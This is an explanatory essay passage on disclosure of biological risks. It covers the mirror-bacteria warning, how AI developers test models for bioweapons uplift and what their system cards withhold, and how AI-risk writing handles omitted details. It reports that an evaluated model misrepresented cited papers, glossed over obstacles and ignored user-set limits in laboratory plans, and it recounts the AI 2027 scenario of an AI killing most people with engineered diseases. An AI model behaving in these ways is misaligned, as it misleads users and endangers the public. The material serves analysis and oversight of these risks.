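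The group also published much more detail than specialists usually do. On the five-level scale in the Quillon fever table, they went well past the broad class and properties of the threat and explained the mechanism at length. Other scientists needed the mechanism to check the argument, and it was of little immediate use to an attacker, who would first have to create an organism that the world's best laboratories could not make. By the earlier exposure-time calculation, the first years of publicity carried almost no danger.

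### Why the same reasons may fail elsewhere

Suppose a small team could produce Quillon fever next year with equipment it already owned, and no honest scientist had any reason to make it. There would be no well-meaning researchers for a public warning to dissuade, and attackers could use the warning straight away. Neither of the group's reasons for going public would hold. The cases in the previous section fall somewhere between this one and mirror bacteria.

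| Case | Would honest scientists get there without a warning? | Could an attacker soon use what was published? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Probably, since some had grants for it | Very unlikely, on most estimates |
| Contagious bird flu, 2011 | Two teams already had | Possibly, and the government's advisers disagreed |
| Horsepox, 2017 | One team already had | Critics feared so, because of the link to smallpox |
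| Quillon fever, as imagined here | No | Yes |

On this view, Relman's two disclosure decisions are consistent. He helped publicise an organism that nobody could yet create, and he withheld the name of the pathogen in the chatbot's plan.

Scientists also lost little by giving up mirror bacteria, an advantage that the two stated reasons leave out. The mirror molecules that might make good drugs can be made without the bacteria, so Adamala and colleagues judged the organism's benefits to be limited. Smith doubts there will be strong commercial pressure to build it. Scientists are much less likely to accept a warning if heeding it means abandoning a promising treatment, and publicising the danger may then produce a long public argument without stopping the work. That is roughly what happened with bird flu research, whose defenders thought it would help health officials prepare for a pandemic.

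Governments and scientists could also prevent this threat by stopping anyone from taking the final steps. That is possible for something that doesn't exist yet and takes rare skills to make. If the danger comes from an organism that already exists, or from materials that thousands of laboratories stock, a public warning can't remove it. Someone would have to build a defence, and officials could often begin that work without describing the threat publicly.

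### What the warning changed

The most immediate change was among the scientists. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nobody inspects laboratories for this, so the claim rests on what researchers say about their own plans. But the field is small, and Smith says everyone who had announced the goal joined the discussions and now opposes it.

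In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers discussed mirror life at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where geneticists had agreed on safety rules for their own field 50 years earlier. Nearly 100 people signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The US National Academies also held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

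Several funders in the United States have since confirmed that they will not support research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Ornes names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as one of them, which also backs the Fund. The American policy of July 2026 also rules out federal money for such research.

Ornes reports that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror-life cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the risks, noting that progress with mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life", in Russian), the board warned that mirror cells could in some scenarios spread among people or in the environment, with potentially catastrophic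 results.

A UNESCO recommendation does not bind governments, and existing law covers only part of the problem. In *The story of mirror life* (Marshall, 2025), Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, said that the Biological Weapons Convention is worded broadly enough to prohibit mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it was not written to stop a scientist from making them out of curiosity. Szostak added that a malicious group would be very hard to stop whatever the law said.

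In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy for the United States that rejects secrecy as "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills already exist around the world. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* lists its main points. RAND's researchers want the United States to work openly with China in particular, since a pact among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Governments that hear of a rival's secret interest in a weapon may start their own programme, as Flyorov urged Stalin to do when Western physicists stopped publishing. The 2024 rationale for disclosure barely touched on this diplomatic argument.

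On 28 September 2026, the National University of Singapore hosted another international conference on mirror life. kz24.news attributes the latest rise in interest to an article in The Economist, which urged countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms and to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components.

### The scientists who disagree

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who makes mirror-image molecules, set out the fullest public objection in *Nature*. Zhu (2025) accepts that prohibiting anything, mirror-image or not, that could endanger human health or the environment should be uncontroversial. But he thinks mirror organisms are "well beyond the reach of present-day science", and that talk of limits could damage useful research long before any danger exists.

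Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response. Researchers are already developing dozens of them as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. Zhu also mentions calorie-free sweeteners and enzymes that break down plastic as possible uses. He compares early restrictions to banning alternating current before cities had electricity. If dangers this remote justify a moratorium, he argues, chemistry, physics and computer science would need similar rules for many others.

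Adamala and colleagues did not ask for most of the limits that this argument opposes. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, and they wanted that work to continue. The dispute is over a few components that would help drug discovery but also bring a mirror organism closer. Zhu has spent years trying to make one of these, which Adamala considers the natural place to stop. A general warning was enough to turn scientists against creating the organism, but it did not establish how close to it they can safely get.

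They also differ over when to act. Zhu proposes updating the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He believes governments would still have time after that to prevent harmful mirror organisms. RAND's researchers think this approach offers little protection, because there may be few reliable early signs and containment could already be impossible by the time someone first succeeds.

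Zhu's checkpoint may also come sooner than he expected. In July 2026, Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in The New York Times that Adamala had built a synthetic cell, which she and her colleague Drew Endy now want to make more fully alive. The work had not yet gone through peer review. Adamala and Endy both signed the 2024 warning. They are not breaking its terms, because the group said that much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. A critic could still point out that these terms permit much of the research in the group's own field.

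Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would do much harm. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that such a bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also questioned raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. More than a year later he told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of things that might harm humanity, though he wanted scientists to keep studying it because so much was unknown. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University told Marshall that mirror bacteria might die outside the laboratory. She added that even well-resourced states have struggled to make biological weapons.

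Some critics point out that certain sugars on living cells occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than the isolated mirror proteins that researchers have tested. Scientists could study this with harmless mirror molecules, without making a living organism.

The critics have not persuaded Esvelt, who told Ornes that nobody had seriously challenged the central hypothesis and that the main uncertainty was which mirror bacterium would be worst. That is too dismissive, since the point about sugars bears directly on whether the immune system would respond. But Zhu and Markus Schmidt are mostly arguing about timing and priorities. Schmidt, who works at a research company in Vienna, told Marshall that biology has far more pressing challenges. A mirror bacterium could be decades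 away and still be disastrous. Ellington and Vogel dispute the danger itself, but neither has claimed to prove that a mirror bacterium would be safe.

People on both sides of the debate have interests that could bias them. Zhu works on mirror molecules and declares competing interests in *Nature*. Sven Klussmann, who warned in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* against restricting research too early, founded a pharmaceutical company. On the other side, Open Philanthropy lent staff to the working group and paid Esvelt and three others for their work on the article or the report. Adamala gave up a project she had a grant for, which makes it harder to suspect her of exaggerating for her own benefit.

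People who often disagree with each other have also accepted the warning. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson discusses a 2026 paper by the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, whom he describes as fierce supporters of gain-of-function research. They conclude that creating mirror organisms fails their own test for risky experiments. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of gain-of-function research, agrees with them about mirror life but complains that they don't hold virology to the same standard.

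### What the private years gained and cost

The review stayed private for nearly three years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman, which gave specialists a chance to refute the concern before it became public. If an immunologist had found a decisive error in 2023, the false alarm would not have frightened newspaper readers or led any laboratory to lose a grant. The privacy also helped people change their minds. Glass and Adamala could work through an argument against their own research before they had defended that research in public. Some of the scientists best placed to oppose the article ended up co-writing it.

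Lentzos called the early warning "exemplary" because scientists usually consult the public when careers and large sums already depend on a technology. She was praising how early the group published relative to the technology's development, but the group could still have spoken sooner.

The private review also had drawbacks. The NSF was funding work towards mirror cells from 2019, and Ornes places the group's meetings with the agency in the second half of 2024. Some scientists spent part of those years pursuing a goal that they later abandoned. As far as anyone knows, nobody came close to making a mirror bacterium, so the delay seems to have wasted effort and money without making anyone less safe. The group could not have been sure of that in 2022, particularly if it took Church's shorter forecast seriously.

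Openness might have brought chemists, biologists and immunologists together sooner. Glass says chemists didn't know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists didn't realise how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. An open call for criticism in 2022 would have reached people outside the organisers' networks, perhaps including Ellington and the scientists who later raised the point about sugars. It could also have prompted the harmless immune experiments years earlier, and their results might have settled part of the argument by now.

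But much of this did not require a public announcement. A private call to the NSF would have been enough to get an immunologist to look at the grant. The idea had also been in print since 1992, and neither the letter in *Science* nor the alarming headline in *Wired* had led anyone to study it thoroughly. The risk went unexamined mainly because examining it was nobody's job until a funder paid Esvelt to do it, and he could have done much the same reading in public.

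Mirror bacteria are also a test of Expert 7's suspicion that undisclosed scenarios contain severe errors. Insiders worked on this scenario in private and then published it in detail. After nearly two years, critics have questioned its likelihood and timing but have not refuted it, which counts in the insiders' favour. Still, it is a poor guide to the scenarios that remain secret, because the specialists chose to release it after an unusually thorough review. A scenario that a few colleagues discussed informally and then set aside has not had the same scrutiny. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay for general readers, also stresses that the prediction is uncertain and that the danger was not obvious even to experts.

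Researchers have remained careful about detail since publication. In a follow-up study, RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* team is examining which lines of research could lead to mirror life, and it plans to work with the Fund to "minimise information hazards". A detailed account of the remaining steps would help officials decide what to restrict, but it could also serve as a plan for creating mirror life. The general warning needed a wide audience, but a study like this can achieve much of its purpose with a few readers in government and at funding agencies.

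Smith no longer expects a well-meaning scientist to build mirror bacteria. He worries most about malicious people and about AI, which now features in some published disaster scenarios involving them. He told 80,000 Hours that the usual forecast, which puts mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away, does not really account for AI speeding up the research. The case for publishing in 2024 depended on mirror bacteria being years away, so it would have been weaker if AI systems could already supply much of the missing expertise.

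## AI developers' biological tests: what is published and what is kept back

Outsiders have few ways to test how much expertise AI systems can supply, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. Before a company releases a model, it tests what the model can do and then publishes a system card, a document describing the tests, results and safeguards. The biological section omits a good deal, because a complete account would describe the threat scenarios the company worries about and reveal how far its model got with them.

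A typical assessment has five steps. The company chooses threat scenarios, collects test questions and finds proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills to dangerous ones. It may also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Finally, it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Companies usually publish the threshold and the judgement, but reveal little about the scenarios.

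### Scenarios and thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a detailed example. The two names refer to one model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with strict safeguards, and offers Mythos with looser ones to vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, where the main barrier today is a shortage of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

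These definitions stay at the "broad class" level of the Quillon fever table. In line with the Frontier Model Forum's brief, Anthropic does not publish the pathogens, routes or order of steps it has in mind. Some of the relevant knowledge belongs to others. Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions, and that it had learned a great deal from testing models with American and British government institutes.

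Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has overlooked a scenario. This matters because Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold earlier in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online tracker of company policies, the older version concerned help for moderately resourced teams that already had expert support. Anthropic called the change a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might, for instance, make ordinary experts much faster without replacing the best ones. Anthropic may have had good reasons to make a vague threshold more precise, but nobody outside the company can check whether any of its models would have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

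### Test questions

The simplest tests are benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the tests in an earlier round of system cards and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch's researchers considered benchmarks the only results outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers usually release some example questions. The companies had published too little about their other kinds of test for anyone to work out what a score meant.

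Test writers have two reasons to keep most of their questions private. First, a collection of questions about the hardest parts of making a weapon would create an attention hazard even without the answers, because it would show attackers which problems experts consider decisive. Second, if questions appear online, developers may accidentally train later models on them, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the test. Anthropic gives this second reason for trusting two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that has never published the underlying data.

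Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a set of questions with its own rules about who may see what. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions to test whether models refuse dangerous requests, as opposed to whether they know the answers. The questions fall into three groups:

- 249 on the narrow topics most relevant to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to answer for general users
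- 149 on dual-use research, which models could answer for verified scientists
- 144 on harmless biology, or on safe aspects of risky subjects, which models should always answer

SecureBio offers the questions to AI developers for testing models before release. Other biosecurity researchers would have to pass additional vetting to get the highest-risk questions. A public tracker records how often leading models refuse the questions they should refuse and answer the ones they should answer.

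The tracker lets outsiders compare companies without reading any dangerous questions. It also shows attackers which model is the most permissive, much like the list of non-screening DNA companies that Bakerlee and Alexanian warn against. But testing a DNA company means placing a suspicious order, while anyone can find out in a few minutes what a chatbot refuses. The tracker therefore gives attackers little they could not easily learn themselves, and it puts pressure on the companies with the weakest safeguards.

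### Proxy tasks and the law

Some of the missing evidence was never gathered, even in secret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers who study how AI helps people develop weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or violate the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The problem is worst for uplift studies in real laboratories, where people would have to attempt the dangerous work. Information about how states use AI to develop weapons is often classified.

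Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. In one of Dyno's tests, a proxy for designing new biological sequences, the model receives RNA sequences with a score for each but is not told what the scores measure. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. On average, Mythos 5.1 performed better than three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction.

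A proxy task is informative only if it closely resembles the dangerous task, and a developer can't publicly show that it does without describing the dangerous task. Anthropic says success on Dyno's tests is necessary but not sufficient for the ability it worries about, but readers can't verify either part of that claim.

Proxy tests can also be bad. Anthropic plans to retire one in which models try to design DNA that would get past the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of the ten pathogens tested, but Anthropic doubts that a pass means much, because the automatic marking may accept designs that would not work biologically and reject some that would. Anthropic could disclose these doubts without explaining how to get past the screening, and they are more useful to readers than the score.

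### Uplift studies

Anthropic has run several trials in which people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, which the company attributed to weaker models. Anthropic published the design and the scores but kept the plans private.

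A plan that looks good on paper may still fail in the laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some without. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic thought this might mean that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many experts believe. The study is weak evidence either way because it was small and the tasks were easy.

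Hong and colleagues published a much larger laboratory trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks relevant to virology with or without AI. According to Marshall and colleagues, Hong's team registered its plan in advance and did not let the investigators know who was in which group. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without.

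The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but it could easily have missed one because so few people finished. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. The results are therefore compatible with AI nearly doubling a novice's chance of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

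There are other reasons not to be reassured by the trial. The novices with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work, though few finished it. They also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than Mythos 5.1. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a meeting where one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had tested models created in 2022. The delay for Hong and colleagues was far shorter, but it still mattered. The trial also tested beginners, so it can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist.

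Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This example is limited evidence about biology, since Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with a chemical weapon after failing with biological ones. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' study suggest that laboratory work still stopped most beginners in 2025, with or without AI.

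The trial is also good evidence that researchers can publish this kind of work safely. Hong and colleagues published their study design and how often people succeeded, and neither tells an attacker how to do anything new. A finding that AI gave little help is easier to publish than an alarming one, because it doesn't attract attackers. But *LLM Novice Uplift* reported the opposite finding for tasks done on computers, and it also described its methods and results without giving instructions for causing harm. Readers can compare the two studies without company secrets or classified information, and together they suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

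### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but concluded that it does not reach CB-2. The table lists some of the evidence.

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Result | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable | The tasks |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts | Most of the questions |
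| RNA prediction and design | Better on average than three-quarters of the human participants | The data |
| Ratings by biology experts | Median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness | The scenarios and conversations |
| Planning exercise on a crop disease | Generalists almost matched specialists | The plans |

The model passed Anthropic's threshold for notable performance on almost every automated test, including both tests meant to give early warning of CB-2. Anthropic based its negative conclusion mostly on the findings of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had original ideas, went along with weak questions instead of challenging them, and reassured users about obstacles until the users objected. It almost never invented citations but sometimes misrepresented the cited papers' findings. It also produced laboratory plans that ignored limits users had set. Anthropic reasons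 that a world-leading specialist would not make these mistakes, and that a team without one might not catch them.

No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models the top score of 4, which is for insights that few experts could provide. Two chemistry experts compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic publishes the full scoring scale, but outsiders can't tell whether the third expert was stricter than the others, asked about something harder or used the model badly.

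The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team scored higher than one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

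CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce experts, and in this exercise it largely did. Anthropic agrees that the generalists nearly matched the specialists, but notes that the specialists still spotted technical problems that the model missed. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody tested the plans in a field or laboratory. The specialists may also have been well below world-leading level, in which case matching them would not meet the CB-2 definition. Anthropic could describe the exercise openly because it was about defending crops, so readers can weigh this evidence themselves.

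Another weakness is that most of the experts used an earlier copy of the model without the usual safety training, which Anthropic gave them so that it would not refuse their questions. The company suspects that this copy had worse judgement than the final model, so some of the failings behind the negative conclusion may have been exaggerated. It saw similar failings in the final version, but says that the issue modestly lowers its confidence.

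In June, in its card for the preceding model, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had already called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than before and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It has since treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models. It restricted access to dual-use biology more tightly for Mythos 5 and 5.1 than for its weaker models, even though it had judged that neither crossed the CB-2 threshold. A mistake in that judgement would therefore matter less, because some of the extra protection is already in place.

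Some outsiders have checked the published evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that so much depends on the opinions of what may be fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also noticed that Dyno's human participants had two to three hours for the RNA task, while the model had a limit of one million tokens, the units in which companies charge for text. Those tokens cost about $50, while the reviewers estimate that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour. The model might have done better with a higher limit. The reviewers could find this possible flaw only because Anthropic had published both limits, which are of no use to an attacker.

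### Comparing companies

OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", as quoted by Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI first applied the safeguards for this level in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its models had reached the threshold, and it also classified GPT-5.5 as High in 2026. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. Google DeepMind judged both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for weapons, although Gemini 3 Pro triggered an early warning.

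Each company wrote its own threshold, chose its own tests and decided how much caution to apply when the results were unclear, so these judgements don't show which company's model is the most dangerous. Gemini may be less capable in biology than Claude, or Google may demand stronger evidence before it declares a threshold crossed. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report their biological and chemical results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. They add that it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

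*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common reporting standard, initially for chemical and biological benchmarks. Companies would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. They could explain most of this without releasing the test questions. A shared standard would also make it easier for readers to see what a company had left out.

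### Keeping data out of the models

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. This matters most for specialised models that learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as chatbots learn from text. Evo 2, which can design new genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The training data for another model, ESM3, also left out some viral sequences.

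Jaspreet Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. They risk making a model less useful for medicine by excluding too much data, or leaving it dangerous by excluding too little. The DNA companies that Expert 5 described have to make similar guesses.

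In February 2026, Pannu and more than 100 other researchers called for restrictions on a small part of biological data. *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, by Iraola Iribarren, describes their five levels. Everyday biological data would stay open to anyone. Basic viral sequences would require a login, and controls would tighten for data that links viruses to traits such as how easily they spread. The strictest rules would apply to data on human viruses made more dangerous by modification. Legitimate scientists could still get access, but data holders would check their identity and record their downloads.

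The proposal guides developers by naming kinds of data rather than particular files, so it gives an attacker little help. It works best for data that nobody has released yet. Much of the older data is already online, and if developers make a model freely downloadable, anyone can train it further on the data the developers left out. The researchers want governments to review the restrictions regularly as the science changes. Without these reviews, a restriction based on a cautious guess in 2026 could block useful medical research long after the reason for it had gone.

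### Companies that mark their own work

There is a strong case for keeping the tests themselves private, because secrecy protects the public from attackers. But it also protects the company from criticism, and the same company chooses the scenarios, sets the threshold, interprets the results and earns money if the model goes on sale.

The reasons for secrecy are also hard to separate. Anthropic explains at the front of the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the full version contains proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Only the material that could help attackers is an information hazard, and the company could easily label each gap with its reason, as Relman did for his omissions.

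Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that for eleven months its biological filters had not run on conversations with outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later had another of its models search the conversations for harmful biology. That model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They may well be right, and Anthropic deserves some credit for revealing a mistake outsiders might never have found. Still, the company investigated itself with its own model, and nobody else can read the conversations, so the public has to rely on its account.

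The public also depends on developers for evidence about actual attackers. Only a developer can see what people ask its models, so the public learns about the attempts that the developer notices and decides to report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of activity that the company says it disrupted over the previous months.

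Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence without publishing details that would help an attacker. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, read non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered AI speeding up research, not biology. METR concluded publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, without revealing what it had read. SecureBio has reviewed a more recent Risk Report with similar access. The LessWrong reviewers want the same for the biological section of every major system card. For Mythos 5.1, Dyno marked its own tests and the firm Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise, but Anthropic reported no independent assessment of whether the model had reached CB-2.

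Independent evaluators are hard to find in such a small field. SecureBio wrote or helped to write all the automated tests that Anthropic uses for CB-1, and its staff also worked on BioTIER and the STREAM standard. An organisation that supplies a company's tests is not an ideal judge of whether those tests are good enough, even if its people are scrupulous. Government institutes have fewer commercial ties and can see classified information, but their testing is often voluntary and at the companies' invitation, and they also keep some information secret.

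AI companies could now safely publish some of the information that outsiders lack, such as how many experts rated a model, how the company chose them and what result would have changed its conclusion. The LessWrong reviewers had to estimate the number of experts for Mythos 5.1, and the exact number would not help an attacker.

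## Writing about AI risk when the worst examples are withheld

Few people read system cards, so most of what the public hears about AI and biological weapons comes from essays, interviews and news stories, whose writers have to make a danger convincing without describing it in full. Four prominent examples from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they describe and in whether their writers say they left anything out.

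### Four accounts of the same fear

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most open about what he leaves out. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he won't explain how to make biological weapons, "for reasons that should be obvious". He writes that some agents could kill millions of people, but only if someone takes specific steps that are not widely known. He names neither the agents nor the steps. He worries most that a chatbot could coach someone of average ability through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help a customer fix a computer. In a footnote, he adds that companies should not have to disclose which steps they block, and that the transparency laws in California and New York allow for this.

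Amodei is withholding a method, and he doesn't claim to know of a secret disease worse than those in the textbooks. His more frightening example is mirror life, which scientists had already made public.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the near future, offered as a serious forecast. It gives exact figures for computing power and the number of AI copies at work, and even a committee's 6–4 vote. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen engineered diseases that spread unnoticed. The attack takes up a few lines, which describe the diseases only by their effects and don't mention that anything was left out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the writers withheld details out of caution or had none to give.

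The brevity is surprising because the writers say their project "calls for concreteness". They think it would have lost much of its value if they had merely asserted that a very intelligent AI would find some way to win. They were more careful about persuasion. They expected readers to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything, so they wrote a plot that would still work if the AI were only as persuasive as an ordinary lobbyist. They could have made the plot depend less on extraordinary weapons too, since by 2030 their AI runs most of the economy and commands armies of drones, and could presumably win without an extraordinary disease.

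In a long 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, what kept him up at night. He described the Soviet weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s and then mirror bacteria, both in some detail. He never hinted at a worse scenario that he couldn't discuss. He mentioned information hazards only once, to explain why his team decided not to compile a list of ways to attack crops.

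In a July 2026 column, Axios reported that AI leaders privately feared a killer pathogen that would spread too silently, widely and quickly to stop. The column's writers outlined in general terms how an attack might unfold and called the scenario plausible but not likely. They did not suggest that the leaders were withholding anything worse. The fear was not very private, since a month earlier the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter warning of AI-derived biological weapons.

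The Axios writers supported the fear with the survey of 272 researchers, whose estimates of the chance of a catastrophe rise from 12% to above 20% if nobody tries to reduce the risks. But the survey covered much more than biology, and purely economic damage could count as a catastrophe, so neither figure is an estimate of the chance of a killer pathogen.

| Account | Most specific detail about biology | Does it admit to an omission? | Reason given |
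|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The mechanism of mirror life, already public | Yes, the method of making weapons | "Obvious" |
| *AI 2027* | The effects of imaginary diseases | Not where it describes the attack | None there |
| Snyder-Beattie's interview | Soviet weapons and the mechanism of mirror bacteria | Yes, a list of attacks on crops that his team chose not to make | Information hazards |
| Axios | The properties of an unnamed pathogen and a general sequence of events | No | None |

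None of these accounts of an attack depends on a secret scenario. Amodei's readers have to trust him about some missing steps, but they already know that biological weapons exist and that chatbots give advice. Specialists ask for much more trust when they say they know of scenarios worse than any in print.

### What the experts' word is worth

The value of that stronger claim as evidence depends on how often experts would make it if they were wrong. Suppose a reader is 30% confident that experts know of a scenario that is worse than anything published and would stand up to scrutiny. An expert then tells her that one exists, but gives no details. Suppose also that experts would make this claim with probability 0.9 if right and 0.5 if mistaken.

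In 1,000 such cases, the scenario would be real in 300, and experts would make the claim in 270 of them. They would also mistakenly make it in 350 of the other 700. The claim would be true in 270 of the 620 cases where experts make it, so the reader's confidence should rise from 30% to about 44%.

Now suppose that reviewers who hope to find a mistake examine the details before any expert speaks. If this cuts the chance of a mistaken claim from 0.5 to 0.1, experts would make only 70 mistaken claims, and 270 of their 340 claims would be true. Her confidence should then rise to about 79%, even though she still knows nothing about the scenario itself.

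In general, if *a* is the chance that experts make the claim when they are right and *b* is the chance when they are mistaken, her new level of confidence is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

The table shows how it changes under other invented assumptions.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert makes the bare claim | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% |
| The expert gains money or status by making it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
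| Experts with real secrets tend to keep quiet | 0.4 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Hostile reviewers check it first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% |
| The reviewers also reject some real scenarios | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% |

In the third row, the claim lowers the reader's confidence. An expert who knew something terrible might not hint at it, for fear of drawing attention to it, while a colleague with a weaker idea talked freely. It is hard to know how common this is, but a reader shouldn't assume that the people who drop the most hints have the worst secrets.

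Hearing the claim from several experts helps only if they reached their views separately. With the original figures, three independent experts would raise the reader's confidence to 71%, and five would raise it to 89%. If all five had heard about the scenario from the same colleague and believed him, it would stay at about 44%. AI leaders probably read many of the same reports and consult some of the same advisers, so the near-unanimity that Axios found is weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent experts.

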